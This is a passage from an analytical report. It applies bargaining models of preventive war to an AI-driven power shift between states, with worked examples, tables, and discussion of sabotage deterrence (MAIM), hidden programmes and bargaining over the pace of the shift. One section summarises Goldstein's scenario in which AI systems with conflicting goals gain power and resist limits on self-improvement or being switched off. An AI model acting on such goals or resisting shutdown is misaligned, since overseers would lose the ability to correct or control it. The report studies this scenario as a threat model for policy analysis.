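If R's chance rises within four weeks, discounting hardly matters. The later chance of 0.95 is worth 0.996 × 0.95, or about 0.95, so the rise counts for 0.45. If the rise takes two years, the later chance is worth 0.907 × 0.95 = 0.86 and the rise counts for 0.36, still well above 0.25. S attacks in both cases, and the largest loss S would accept falls only from 31% to 27%.

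The two-year takeoff does weaken the motive to attack in one respect. S's gain from attacking, compared with the best credible peace, is about 16% of the whole stream of benefits with a four-week takeoff and 9% with a two-year takeoff. Anything the model leaves out that favours peace, such as a leader's fear of losing office after a failed war, is more likely to outweigh the smaller gain.

In a ten-year takeoff, S would not start the war. The later chance of winning is worth only 0.614 × 0.95 = 0.58, which is 0.08 above even odds. S would therefore start only a war that destroyed less than 8% of the value, and this one would destroy 20%. If the rise took twenty years, discounting would outweigh R's gains in every year, and S would not prefer war even if it destroyed nothing.

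However, a rise that takes ten years can still lead to war. At a discount rate of 2%, the later chance is worth 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78, so the rise counts for 0.28 and S attacks. Even at 5%, S attacks if R sets the terms, because a steady rise of this size would then have to take at least 12 years to avoid war.

If eight quiet years precede the steep rise, S waits and attacks in year eight, just before the rise begins. So a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's measure of economic growth can still cause war if the armed forces field most of the new weapons at the end.

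AI might instead raise R's chances only in a regional war, and by less. A rise to 0.8 within a year would count for 0.26, just enough for S to attack, while a rise to 0.7 would count for 0.17, and S would keep the peace.

The stakes also matter, because d is a share of what the two sides are fighting over. If the same fighting were over something worth half as much, d would be 0.4 and the threshold would be 0.67, and no rise from even odds can be that large. So a regional lead is most likely to cause war where the region is extremely valuable to S.

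### What a later war would cost

If both sides have a secure second strike, S has no motive for preventive war at any speed of takeoff. Suppose war would destroy 60% of the value at stake. R's probability of winning would then have to rise by more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to give S a motive, and no probability can rise by more than 1. S could expect 0.2 of the value from a war now. After the takeoff, R could expect 0.38 from a war, so it could leave S as much as 0.62 in peace.

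If R set the terms instead, it could leave S only 0.02, and S would attack if R's chance of winning rose by more than 10 points within a year. But a working second strike should also keep R from becoming that likely to win. If R's chance stays at or below 0.6, as the previous section assumed for a slow takeoff in which S keeps its second strike, S does not attack, whoever sets the terms.

A decisive strategic advantage has the opposite effect, because it makes R's later war cheap as well as easy to win. The condition then needs two war costs, d₀ for a war now and d₁ for a war after the takeoff. S attacks if

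(1 − p₀)(1 − d₀) + δ^T p₁(1 − d₁) > 1.

With p₁ = 0.99, d₁ = 0.02 and a takeoff of one year, the second term is 0.952 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.924, so the most S can get in peace is 0.076 of the benefit. A war now gives S half of whatever survives, which exceeds 0.076 as long as the war destroys less than about 85% of the benefit.

A war that destroyed 85% of the benefit would leave S with an expected 7.5%, but S is willing to fight because peace would be worth almost nothing to S. R would lose far more from the war, since it would keep 92% in peace and could expect less than 8% from fighting.

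The next table gives the most destructive war that S would start, for takeoffs of different lengths and three assumptions about a later war. R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in every case.

| Length of takeoff | Later war as destructive as a war now | Later war destroys 20% | Later war destroys 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 33% | 58% | 93% |
| One year | 31% | 51% | 85% |
| Two years | 28% | 44% | 76% |
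| Five years | 22% | 24% | 52% |
| Ten years | 10% | None | 19% |

The assumed destructiveness of a later war matters more than the speed of the takeoff. S would accept a loss of 52% to prevent a five-year takeoff that let R win a later war almost undamaged, but only 33% to prevent a four-week takeoff that left war as destructive as before. If war stays equally destructive, shortening a takeoff from two years to four weeks adds about 5 points to the loss S would accept. In a two-year takeoff, letting R win almost undamaged adds 48 points.

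Which of these outcomes follows depends on whether AI that matches people at most work would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. The collection by Kreps and colleagues takes up this question. If AI mainly spread such capabilities, later wars would probably become more destructive, and S would have less reason to fight now. If it let R disarm S, S's nuclear weapons would protect it only until R was ready, and S might take greater risks in the last year that its deterrent worked than at any earlier time.

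The 85% figure depends on the model's questionable assumption that losing a war is no worse than getting nothing in peace. A country that loses a nuclear war loses its cities and much of its population as well as the thing in dispute. If defeat cost S an extra amount equal to half the value at stake, S would accept a loss of only about 35%. If the extra cost were 85% of that value or more, S would not start a war even in the year before R gained its advantage.

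Governments might disagree about that extra cost. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that destruction was better than submission. Someone who believed it would set the extra cost of defeat at zero or lower. Most people who would have to live through the war would probably set it much higher.

### What extra speed changes

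A faster takeoff gives S less time to notice the shift, decide what to do and act. S has reason to attack only while its odds of winning are good enough. If R's chance of winning rises steadily over two years, S has about seven months in which war is better for it than the best credible peace. After that, S does better to concede. If the rise takes four weeks, S has about twelve days. S has the most time, about eight months, when the rise takes about three years.

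President Kennedy's government had thirteen days between seeing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and reaching a settlement with Moscow. That was enough time to choose a blockade and negotiate, but no one had to argue about what the missiles could do. A government watching a four-week takeoff would have to agree within days that a rival's software was about to change the balance of power. It might well fail to act, and the result would be peace on R's terms.

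The condition also assumes that S fights the whole war at today's odds, which becomes unrealistic when a takeoff is shorter than a war. If S attacks and R's AI keeps improving, the odds move against S during the war. As a rough correction, suppose S's chance of winning is its average chance over the length of the war. With a three-month war, S attacks only if the takeoff lasts between about four months and four and a half years. With a year-long war, S has almost no motive to attack at any takeoff speed.

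Averaging is a crude rule, and it would fail if S's first strike stopped the takeoff. If S could destroy R's data centres on the first day, R's odds would barely change, and a very fast takeoff would again give S a strong motive to attack. The danger of the fastest takeoffs therefore depends on whether S can halt them at once. If R plans such a takeoff, S is also under pressure to act before it begins.

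A fast shift also leaves S with fewer peaceful alternatives. In ten years S could disperse its missiles and rearm, but in a few months it could do little more than attack or give way. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* quotes Levy, who argues that a rapid shift gives the declining state less time to build up its own forces, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival. Levy adds that leaders treat the speed of a shift as a sign of how far ahead the rival will end up. The formula includes neither effect, because it uses time only to discount later benefits.

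States might cope with having so little time by automating decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race could encourage states to let AI make nuclear launch decisions, and that this might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Several governments have given assurances that people will keep control, but the paper doubts that every nuclear power would respect that limit. An automated launch system would make accidental war more likely, even if the shift in power gave neither side a reason to attack.

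### Which state is declining

S, the declining state, could be either the United States or China. It is China if the United States is pulling ahead in AI, and the United States if China is catching up. If the lead opens and then closes, each country is the declining state in turn.

In 2024, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race to stay ahead in AI. He expected a healthy lead to give it time to make AI safe and to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this assumes China would not launch a preventive war before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate China, or disarm it and overthrow its government, with acceptable consequences.

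In the model, Aschenbrenner's plan requires S to wait peacefully while R gains a decisive strategic advantage. S would wait if it doubted that the advantage was coming, if it trusted R, or if a war now would be too terrible. The plan would be most dangerous if S believed Aschenbrenner's forecast.

A brief lead, such as one that espionage soon ends, can cause war for a different reason. Suppose that R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95, stays there for a year and then falls back to 0.5. During that year, R can expect a war to give it 0.76 of the benefit. Once the lead has gone, S can expect 0.4 from a war, which is worth 0.38 a year earlier. These add up to 1.14, more than there is to divide, so R now has the preventive motive and attacks before its lead disappears.

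If R's lead were permanent, S might concede and keep as much as 0.24 of the benefit. If the lead is brief, S can expect R to start a war at the best moment for R, and that war is worth only 0.04 to S. A temporary lead therefore gives S a stronger reason to attack while the odds are even than a permanent one would. R would let its lead fade peacefully only if that took more than about ten years.

This holds only if R can win a war before its lead runs out. If the war lasted three years and R's lead lasted one, R's average chance over the war would be (0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.65. That is a rise of 0.15, too small to give either side a reason to attack. By the same rough averaging rule, R's lead would have to last more than half of the war to create a reason to attack.

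Conquering a large country could easily take longer than a lead of six months, while destroying a missile force or a group of data centres could take days. A short lead would therefore matter most if R used it to stop S catching up. By wrecking S's AI programme, R might extend a lead of a few months to several years without attempting conquest.

### How likely governments are to act on the motive

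Burdette and Demelash (2025) reached a similar conclusion about leading states in the first full study of preventive war over AI, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or to deny those advantages to a rival. From three scenarios, they judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

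The model gives some support to this ranking, since a dominant state has reason to fight over a slower shift than a state equal to its rival does. With d = 0.2, a leader with a 0.95 chance of winning prefers war if its rival will draw level within about ten years. A state with even odds prefers war only if its chance of winning will fall to 0.05 within about 4.8 years.

The gap widens if the leader's AI reduces how much a war now would destroy. If a war now would destroy 2% of the value and a war after the rival had caught up would destroy 20%, the leader prefers to attack even if catching up would take the rival 36 years. The 36-year figure assumes that the rival cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the rival can, a war now would destroy far more than 2%, and the leader has much less reason to attack.

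A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the same conclusions but refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive war. According to passages quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, four variables in its framework shape the pressure to attack: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. The formula includes the shift and the cost of war, but it treats effectiveness and inevitability very simply.

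The model assumes that war settles the matter permanently, but a strike on data centres might only delay R. In the example where R gains a decisive advantage after one year, a further year's delay is worth to S at most 4.4% of the whole stream of benefits, and a five-year delay at most 20%, even supposing that S would enjoy the entire benefit in the extra years. S would have to weigh these gains against the damage from R's retaliation, which could be enormous if R had nuclear weapons. On these figures, a strike that gains one year is hard to justify, even when a war that ended the threat permanently would be worthwhile.

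The model also assumes that R will certainly use its new power, but S may think that R would leave it alone. Suppose S expects to keep half the benefit if R is restrained and 0.076 if R presses its advantage, and that a war now would destroy half the total benefit. War is worth 0.25 to S, so S attacks only if it thinks the chance that R will press its advantage is above about 59%. Leaders who consider conflict inevitable would put that chance near 100%, so S's estimate can determine whether it attacks when the other variables are held fixed.

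The study concludes that leaders are most likely to attack if they think AGI will make economies grow extremely fast and give its owner a decisive military edge. The risk is greater still if they expect the change to come quickly and the first country to develop AGI to keep its lead. The claim about growth and military advantage fits the model closely, because a decisive advantage raises p₁ and lowers d₁. The model only partly supports the claims about speed and durability. Whether the shift takes two years or twenty matters a great deal, but whether it takes four weeks or two years matters much less. A lasting lead gives R time to win, but a lead that will soon end also gives R a reason to fight before it does.

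All of these variables concern what leaders believe, so explaining powerful AI to a government could make it more willing to attack. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, who can either tell policymakers how much powerful AI might change the world or mostly avoid the subject. The models support this concern, since a government that expects no shift in power has no preventive motive. But a government can also learn that its second-strike forces are likely to survive, and that belief removes the motive too.

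*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight, and each corresponds to a part of the model. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence expect no large rise in p, and the nuclear weapons of the United States and China make d₀ very high. Cyberattacks and strikes on data centres also might not eliminate a rival's programme, in which case attacking would not prevent the shift. However, according to the paper, clear evidence that a rival's AI is undergoing an intelligence explosion might lead a state to risk nuclear war.

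Such evidence would weaken only one of these obstacles. It would convince leaders that a large shift was coming, but it would not make data centres easier to destroy permanently or nuclear war less terrible. The heavy losses from war now would stop mattering only if leaders also believed that AI would remove their second strike. This is probably why Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely is consistent with the arithmetic for a decisive advantage, in which S accepts almost any loss. The arithmetic shows how S would act if it held several beliefs at once, and few governments are likely to hold them all.

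*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out a similar chain of beliefs. It examines the idea that states will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of artificial superintelligence. The argument is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States developed superintelligence alone, that China would act to prevent this, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

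In the model, expecting near-total disempowerment corresponds to the case of decisive advantage, where R can win a later war with almost no losses. If China expected to keep its second-strike capability, it could expect far better terms in peace, and the second claim would lose most of its support. That claim also depends on sabotage causing more than a short delay.

A war might also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. This fits Levy's view that the preventive motive usually adds to other causes of war. A government that already wanted to fight over Taiwan might become more willing to do so if it also expected to fall behind in AI, even if the coming shift was too small to meet the condition by itself.

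### When the rising party is an AI system

Goldstein, a philosopher, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between AI itself, the rising side, and humanity, the declining side. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. As in the example used here, each side has even odds of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, so war is worth 0.4 to each. He expects AI's chance of winning to rise because more data and computing power make AI more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may improve itself. Humanity could not trust a bargain that AI would later be strong enough to break, and might attack first. To reduce the danger, he proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems.

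The main difference from a conflict between states is that people build the rising party, so they can slow its growth without fighting a war. That becomes harder once AI systems can resist. Goldstein points out that a deal over whether AI may improve itself, or whether people may switch it off, would shift power, so neither side could easily compromise. He leaves out AI vastly stronger than humanity, because it would lose so little in a conflict that bargaining models would no longer apply. But the prospect of such an AI corresponds to a later war in which R loses almost nothing, and the formula gives S the strongest reason to act beforehand in that case.

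## Uncertain and hidden takeoffs

The models so far assume that R and S both know how R's chance of winning will change. A government deciding whether to attack over AI would have to rely on a forecast, because nobody knows whether or when AI will take off or how much military power would follow, and R might conceal what it is doing. Uncertainty can stop a declining state from attacking, but it can also lead to a war over a shift that would never have happened.

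### A takeoff that may not happen

Suppose R's AI takes off with probability q. A takeoff would raise R's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95, and without one it would stay at 0.5. If S must decide whether to attack before it knows which will happen, Powell's condition uses the expected rise, 0.45q. If war would destroy a fifth of the value (d = 0.2) and the states are very patient, S attacks when 0.45q exceeds 0.25, which means q is above about 0.56. If war would destroy only a tenth, S attacks when q is above about 0.25. With a 5% discount rate and a takeoff lasting one year, these thresholds rise to 0.64 and 0.31.

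The next table gives the probability of takeoff above which a very patient S attacks, calculated from Powell's condition. In the first two rows, a later war would be as destructive as a war now.

| Effect of a takeoff | War now destroys 10% | War now destroys 20% | War now destroys 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's chance of winning rises to 0.75 | 0.44 | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| R's chance of winning rises to 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.56 | Never attacks |
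| R gains a decisive advantage (a chance of 0.99 in a war that destroys 2%) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

If S expects war to destroy little of the value at stake, it may attack to prevent a takeoff that it thinks will probably not happen. If war would destroy 60% of the value, S would have to be almost 80% sure that a takeoff was coming before it attacked, even if the takeoff would give R a decisive advantage. Few governments could be that confident about a technology on which experts disagree so widely, at least until the takeoff had visibly begun.

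### The value of waiting

S can often wait to decide until it knows more. Whether it should depends on how much its odds will have worsened by then.

Suppose a takeoff would take two years, with R's chance of winning a war rising steadily, and S would need three months to recognise the takeoff. By then R's chance would be about 0.56, and war would be worth 0.36 to S, compared with 0.4 today. If no takeoff came, S could keep as much as 0.6 in peace. If the probability of a takeoff, q, is 0.7, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.36, or about 0.43. That is more than the 0.4 from attacking today, so S waits. A four-week takeoff would be over before S recognised it, leaving S with at most 0.24. Waiting would then be worth at most 0.35, so S would attack at once.

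In this example, S attacks without waiting only if q is above 0.82 for the two-year takeoff, but 0.56 is enough for the four-week one. The table, which ignores discounting, shows what S does at three levels of q.

| S's estimate of q | Takeoff would last four weeks | Takeoff would last two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Waits, and concedes if the takeoff comes | Waits, and attacks if the takeoff comes |
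| 70% | Attacks at once | Waits, and attacks if the takeoff comes |
| 90% | Attacks at once | Attacks at once |

A faster takeoff therefore makes war more likely when S is fairly sure that it is coming, and less likely when S doubts it. If S thinks a takeoff is 70% likely, the prospect of a fast one makes war certain, while a slow one leaves a 30% chance that S finds out no takeoff is coming and doesn't fight. If S thinks it is 40% likely, a fast takeoff never causes a war, because S learns of it too late and has to give way, while a slow one causes a war whenever it happens.

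The length of the takeoff matters here only relative to the time S needs to recognise it. If S needed a year to recognise the two-year takeoff, R's chance would be above 0.7 by then, and S would do better to concede. S would make the same choices as it does in the four-week takeoff.

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe found a similar pattern in a model of nuclear proliferation, in which one state can work on a bomb while another watches its progress imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out, so that state is sometimes surprised by the bomb and sometimes attacks by mistake.

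A nuclear programme has a recognisable end, since a country needs a known amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent. S might see a rival's systems improve for years without knowing which improvement would let the rival's armed forces win a war. S might wait for a clear warning that never came, or mistake an ordinary advance for a sign that this was its last chance to act.

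### Estimating a shift from past trends

Uncertainty about the future can also keep the peace by making S less confident that a recent trend will last. In Bas and Schub's *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017), states must estimate the coming power shift from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Shifting power can still cause war in this model, but less often than in models where states foresee the shift exactly, so a sudden gain by one side is less dangerous than it looks. The paper finds support for the model in data on power shifts and wars between states.

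An example shows why estimates might have this effect. If R's recent gains continued, its chance of winning would rise by 0.4, which is enough for a very patient S to attack when d = 0.2. But some of those gains may be temporary, and S may have measured them badly. If S thinks only half of the trend will last, it expects a rise of 0.2 and does not attack. It can reassess the trend a year later.

This is reassuring only if the past is a fair guide. If automated research sped up AI progress tenfold, a state that had extrapolated from ordinary progress would underestimate the shift in power. It would keep the peace because of that error, and might later face a rival it could no longer resist. A steady trend over many years has the opposite effect, because it gives S little reason to treat the latest gain as a fluke.

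In an earlier paper, *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) study a different kind of uncertainty, about how a war would turn out. They argue that it could lead governments to miscalculate but makes them more prudent on average. If AI made the results of cyberattacks or drone battles harder to predict, this would be a reason to expect fewer wars.

Caution matters a great deal in the example because war is a much bigger gamble than waiting. A war at even odds leaves S with either 0.8 or nothing, while waiting leaves it with as much as 0.6 if there is no takeoff and 0.24 if there is one. Economists often represent caution by giving less weight to each further gain. If S valued each outcome at its square root, for instance, it would not attack even if it were certain that the takeoff was coming.

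Caution does much less to prevent an attack when the possible takeoff would give a decisive advantage, leaving S with only 0.03, because waiting is then a serious gamble too. With d = 0.2, the same cautious government would attack if it put the chance of such a takeoff above about 54%, compared with 35% for a risk-neutral one.

### When the rising state chooses to rise

In the models so far, R grows stronger whatever it does. But governments choose whether to build new weapons, and R might choose not to if it expected S to attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this choice in 2014. In their model, R decides whether to invest in a military programme that will shift power only after a delay. S receives a signal that may reveal the investment, and decides whether to attack before the programme is finished.

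If S is sure to see R's investment, war does not occur. If the programme would shift power too little to justify an attack, S accepts it. If the shift would be large enough to justify one, S would attack before R gained anything, so R does not invest. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a short account of the model for general readers, concludes that the commitment problem cannot lead to war if rivals can see every military investment before it takes effect.

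Suppose that R and S each get 0.5 of the benefit as long as R does not arm. Arming lowers R's payoff by 0.05 and raises its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.95, after which R can demand 0.76 and leave S with 0.24. A war before R finishes arming gives each side 0.4, so S attacks if it sees R arming. R would then end up with 0.35 after subtracting the 0.05 for arming. This is less than the 0.5 it already had, so R does not arm.

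Now suppose S has only a 30% chance of detecting the programme. If S attacked only when it had evidence, R could expect 0.60 from arming, so it would arm. But if S expected R to arm, it would attack without evidence. If S always attacked, R would have no reason to arm, and S would then have no reason to attack.

Neither state can settle on a fixed policy, because the other would exploit it or have reason to change its own. In the model's solution, R arms 47% of the time, and S attacks 67% of the time when it has seen no evidence of arming. War follows in 72% of cases, and in about half of these wars R was not arming. This simplified calculation exaggerates the danger because it leaves out inspections and anything R might offer to calm S's fears.

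S doesn't need perfect intelligence to avoid this. If S has more than about a 58% chance of detecting the programme, R does better not to arm even if S attacks only when it has evidence, so S can safely wait for evidence. If arming would give R a decisive advantage, the threshold rises to about 74%, because R would take a greater risk for a larger prize.

Debs and Monteiro use the model to explain the Iraq war of 2003. Iraq had no active programme to build nuclear weapons, but it could not convince the United States of that. The model can explain the attack even if the American government was uncertain. In the example above, S attacks without evidence if it thinks there is more than a 38% chance that R is arming. If war would destroy only a tenth of the value, the threshold falls to 14%, so a government that expects an easy war will attack on weaker suspicions.

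Iraq's denials were weak evidence because a state that was secretly arming would have denied it too. Political Violence at a Glance makes the same point about Iran, which has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. A government's assurance that its AI is for business and science would be just as uninformative.

### What a rival can see of an AI programme

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that a few companies make most of the specialised chips and that large data centres are expensive, use a lot of energy and are hard to hide. Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate a country's computing power, but they have much more trouble finding out who controls it, what it is used for, and how good the algorithms are.

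Those hidden parts could determine whether a takeoff happens. S might see similar data centres in two countries when only one of them has discovered how to make its AI much better at improving itself.

AI also differs from the weapons programmes in the model because companies would build it even without a military purpose. A secret uranium plant is strong evidence that a country wants a bomb, but a large data centre might be training a military system or answering customers' questions. S could detect the investment every time and still know little about the shift in power that would follow.

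American and Chinese companies already build AI openly and on a huge scale, and no state has attacked to stop them. Under the model, either rival governments don't expect this investment to shift power far enough to justify a war, or they think an attack would bring too many losses or achieve too little. Their restraint so far is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage.

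Brundage reports that leading AI companies are far from able to stop a capable state from stealing their work, and he argues that the United States and China might both gain from stronger protection. But a spy who can steal an AI system can also report how good it is. In the model, better security for R would lower the chance of detection and so might make S more willing to attack on suspicion. It could also make the shift larger, because S would find it harder to copy R's systems.

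### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on the same kind of deterrence as Debs and Monteiro's model. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an arrangement in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, and they suggest making it more stable, for example by clarifying what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres away from cities.

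The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which both sides had a secure second strike and threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens a preventive attack because of what its rival is building, before the rival has used it. This threat keeps the peace only if R believes that S would notice the bid in time, could stop it and would dare to try.

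The hardest part may be noticing the bid in time. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects that outsiders will struggle to measure a rival's progress towards AGI precisely. If R thinks it could hide the decisive step, the threat of sabotage deters it much less. If S knows this, it may act on suspicion, which in the model leads to attacks on states that are not making a bid.

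Stopping the bid may also require more than minor sabotage. Mueller points out that damage small enough to hide or deny will probably have limited effects, and that crippling the large American AI industry by physical attack would take much more than a few minor strikes. S would therefore have to choose between a minor operation that delayed the bid only briefly and a major one that risked war.

The sabotage would also be hard to deter. R could threaten to damage S's AI programme in return, but Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen, which a state losing the race might gladly accept. R would have to threaten something worse, and S might doubt that R would carry that out over a limited or ambiguous attack. These doubts make MAIM's threat of sabotage more believable, but they also mean that a dispute over data centres could escalate.

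MAIM depends on both sides remaining vulnerable, and R has reasons to change that. During the Cold War, neither side could build a missile defence good enough to protect itself, so mutual vulnerability lasted whether or not governments wanted it. A government could leave its data centres exposed to reassure rivals, an option Mueller discusses with reference to *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it could later disperse or harden them. The arrangement would then rest on a promise that R might break as it grew stronger, which is the commitment problem again.

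Mueller adds that China might not want to sabotage American AI. It could let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, collect the results through espionage and try to put them to use faster. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI developed by a private company. If they held these views, MAIM would have little to deter, but there would also be little danger of a preventive war.

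### Whether speed or ambiguity is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps and Brundage draw opposite conclusions about speed. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time will be the long period before AGI, when governments do not know how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She expects each government to assume the worst, build more in response, and fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy. She thinks a quick advance, visible enough for the main powers to follow, would be safer than a slow and secretive one.

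The length of the ambiguous period matters if each year of it carries the same risk of war. With a 1% chance of war by miscalculation each year, the total risk is about 18% over twenty years and 3% over three. A three-year takeoff would then be safer than a twenty-year one unless its yearly risk were above about 6.5%. These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows how much a faster takeoff would raise the yearly risk.

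Kreps's historical evidence comes from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Relations became steadier afterwards, but by then both sides were also building nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so it's hard to tell whether better information or these forces caused the improvement.

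In the terms of the bargaining models, Kreps treats private information as the main cause of war, so that removing it reduces the risk. This fits the model of Debs and Monteiro, in which visible investment does not lead to war, but not Powell's, in which R and S have complete information and S attacks because it foresees its decline. If R's rise is already under way and R cannot or will not stop it, greater visibility could persuade a doubtful S that it must fight.

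In the example above, a government that put the chance of a four-week takeoff at 40% would wait, but it would attack if accurate information raised its estimate to 70%. Information that lowered the estimate would have the opposite effect. Openness therefore prevents war only when the truth is reassuring or when R will change course to avoid an attack.

Kreps avoids this difficulty partly because she expects AGI to be more useful for forecasting than for fighting. She thinks governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and so misread each other less. She also assumes moderate openness about test results and the scale of training, and expects AGI only after 15 to 30 years. She acknowledges that a state could fall behind if it shared information and its rival did not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

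Brundage expects a much faster advance. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months and make governments think a point of no return was close. He calls the war that could result preemptive, though in this report's terms it would be preventive.

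This part of his argument depends on a large value of p' and a short takeoff. S must also believe in both, because it may not fight if it doubts that a fast takeoff is coming. Brundage thinks the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and the slow development of ideas about deterrence, and a rapid AI race might leave no time for either.

Some of the dangers he describes fall outside the bargaining models. In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides respond to each other too quickly for leaders to intervene, which breaks the assumption that each state chooses war deliberately. He also argues that competition leads companies to neglect safety. They sometimes held new AI models back for many months, but two years later they had shortened outside testing to between a few days and a few weeks. A faster takeoff could therefore be more dangerous even if S never considered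 an attack.

Part of the disagreement arises because Kreps compares a fast, visible advance with a slow, hidden one, which leaves out two other combinations. In a slow, visible takeoff, S has time to watch, rearm and talk, and R has a chance to change course before S attacks. In a fast, hidden one, S has neither time nor evidence, so it must act on suspicion or risk finding out too late. The collection's editors think the answer may depend on whether competitive pressure makes governments and companies less open. If it does, the fast, visible advance that Kreps favours may be the least likely of the four.

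Mueller writes that, for deterrence, the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less than the rate decision-makers expect. In the formulas, S therefore uses its own estimates of p', d, q and the length of the takeoff. Mueller drops the assumption that both states know the true values, and with it the assumption that they agree on them.

Suppose R's chance of winning will rise over ten years, but S expects the rise to take two. At a 5% discount rate and with d = 0.2, S attacks, although with a correct forecast it would have kept the peace, at least if it could secure the best credible terms. If S instead expects a two-year rise to take ten, it lets the rise go ahead and then has to accept R's terms. R can also misjudge S. If R does not realise how alarmed S is, it has no reason to slow down or offer more.

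Companies can unintentionally add to a rival state's alarm. An AI developer has good reason to tell investors and customers that its systems will soon transform the world, even while its government is trying to convince a rival that nothing decisive is about to happen. Mueller warns that a government cannot quickly correct such impressions, because foreign observers will look for words and actions that confirm their suspicions. He thinks racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, but holding back might not make rivals trust a state much more.

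## Bargaining over the pace of the shift

If R knows that a fast shift would provoke an attack, it could offer to slow the shift or make it smaller. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) pointed out that the usual models rule this out by assumption. They let states divide the benefits but fix each side's odds of winning a war in advance, although governments have often negotiated over weapons, troop positions and other sources of strength.

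### Trading away future strength

Chadefaux starts with a two-period game in which R makes the offers. R has only one later period in which to exploit its strength, so the shift must be very large to cause war. A patient S attacks only if R's chance of winning will more than double, for example from 0.2 to 0.5.

He then lets the states bargain over a stock of military resources as well as territory. Each state's share of the stock determines its odds in the next period. If R's growing strength alarms S, R can hand over enough resources to keep next period's odds at a level S will accept. Chadefaux proves that the two states then never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

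R gains from such a deal too. In the example of a one-year rise from 0.5 to 0.95, S attacks and each state ends up with 8.4. If R could commit to stopping at 0.78, S would keep the peace, and R's share would be worth about 12.5 today, even if R gave S all of the first year's benefit.

States have made bargains like this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Britain had feared that the Americans would soon outbuild it, and the deal included destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century the minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1951 France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow while giving France early warning of any rearmament.

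Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than they appear in the historical record, because a state that expects trouble may quietly hold back without negotiating. That is plausible but hard to test, since such restraint leaves little evidence. He also acknowledges that the arms control deals of the 1930s either never materialised or failed to prevent Germany's rise.

### Why R might refuse

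R cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as training, morale and knowledge. Chadefaux considers this a minor problem because they add to power mainly in combination with soldiers and equipment, which R can give up. The same reasoning applies to AI, since R cannot forget a better algorithm but can limit the computing power used to run it.

Bargaining is harder when the same resource brings both wealth and power. In Chadefaux's example, China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. He shows that war can then occur if R cares less about the future than S does, because R would have to give up a lot now in return for gains later, which an impatient government won't do.

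He suggests that the most dangerous pair might be a patient, declining autocracy and an impatient, rising democracy. The United States pulling ahead of China in AI would fit that description. But he warns that nobody can observe discount rates directly, and it is far from certain that elected governments are less patient.

Other rivals also complicate the deal, because if R weakens itself to satisfy S, it becomes weaker against them too. In Chadefaux's three-state model, R may therefore prefer war with S to a concession that would lead to greater losses elsewhere. Likewise, a state that slowed its AI programme to reassure one rival would fall back relative to all of them.

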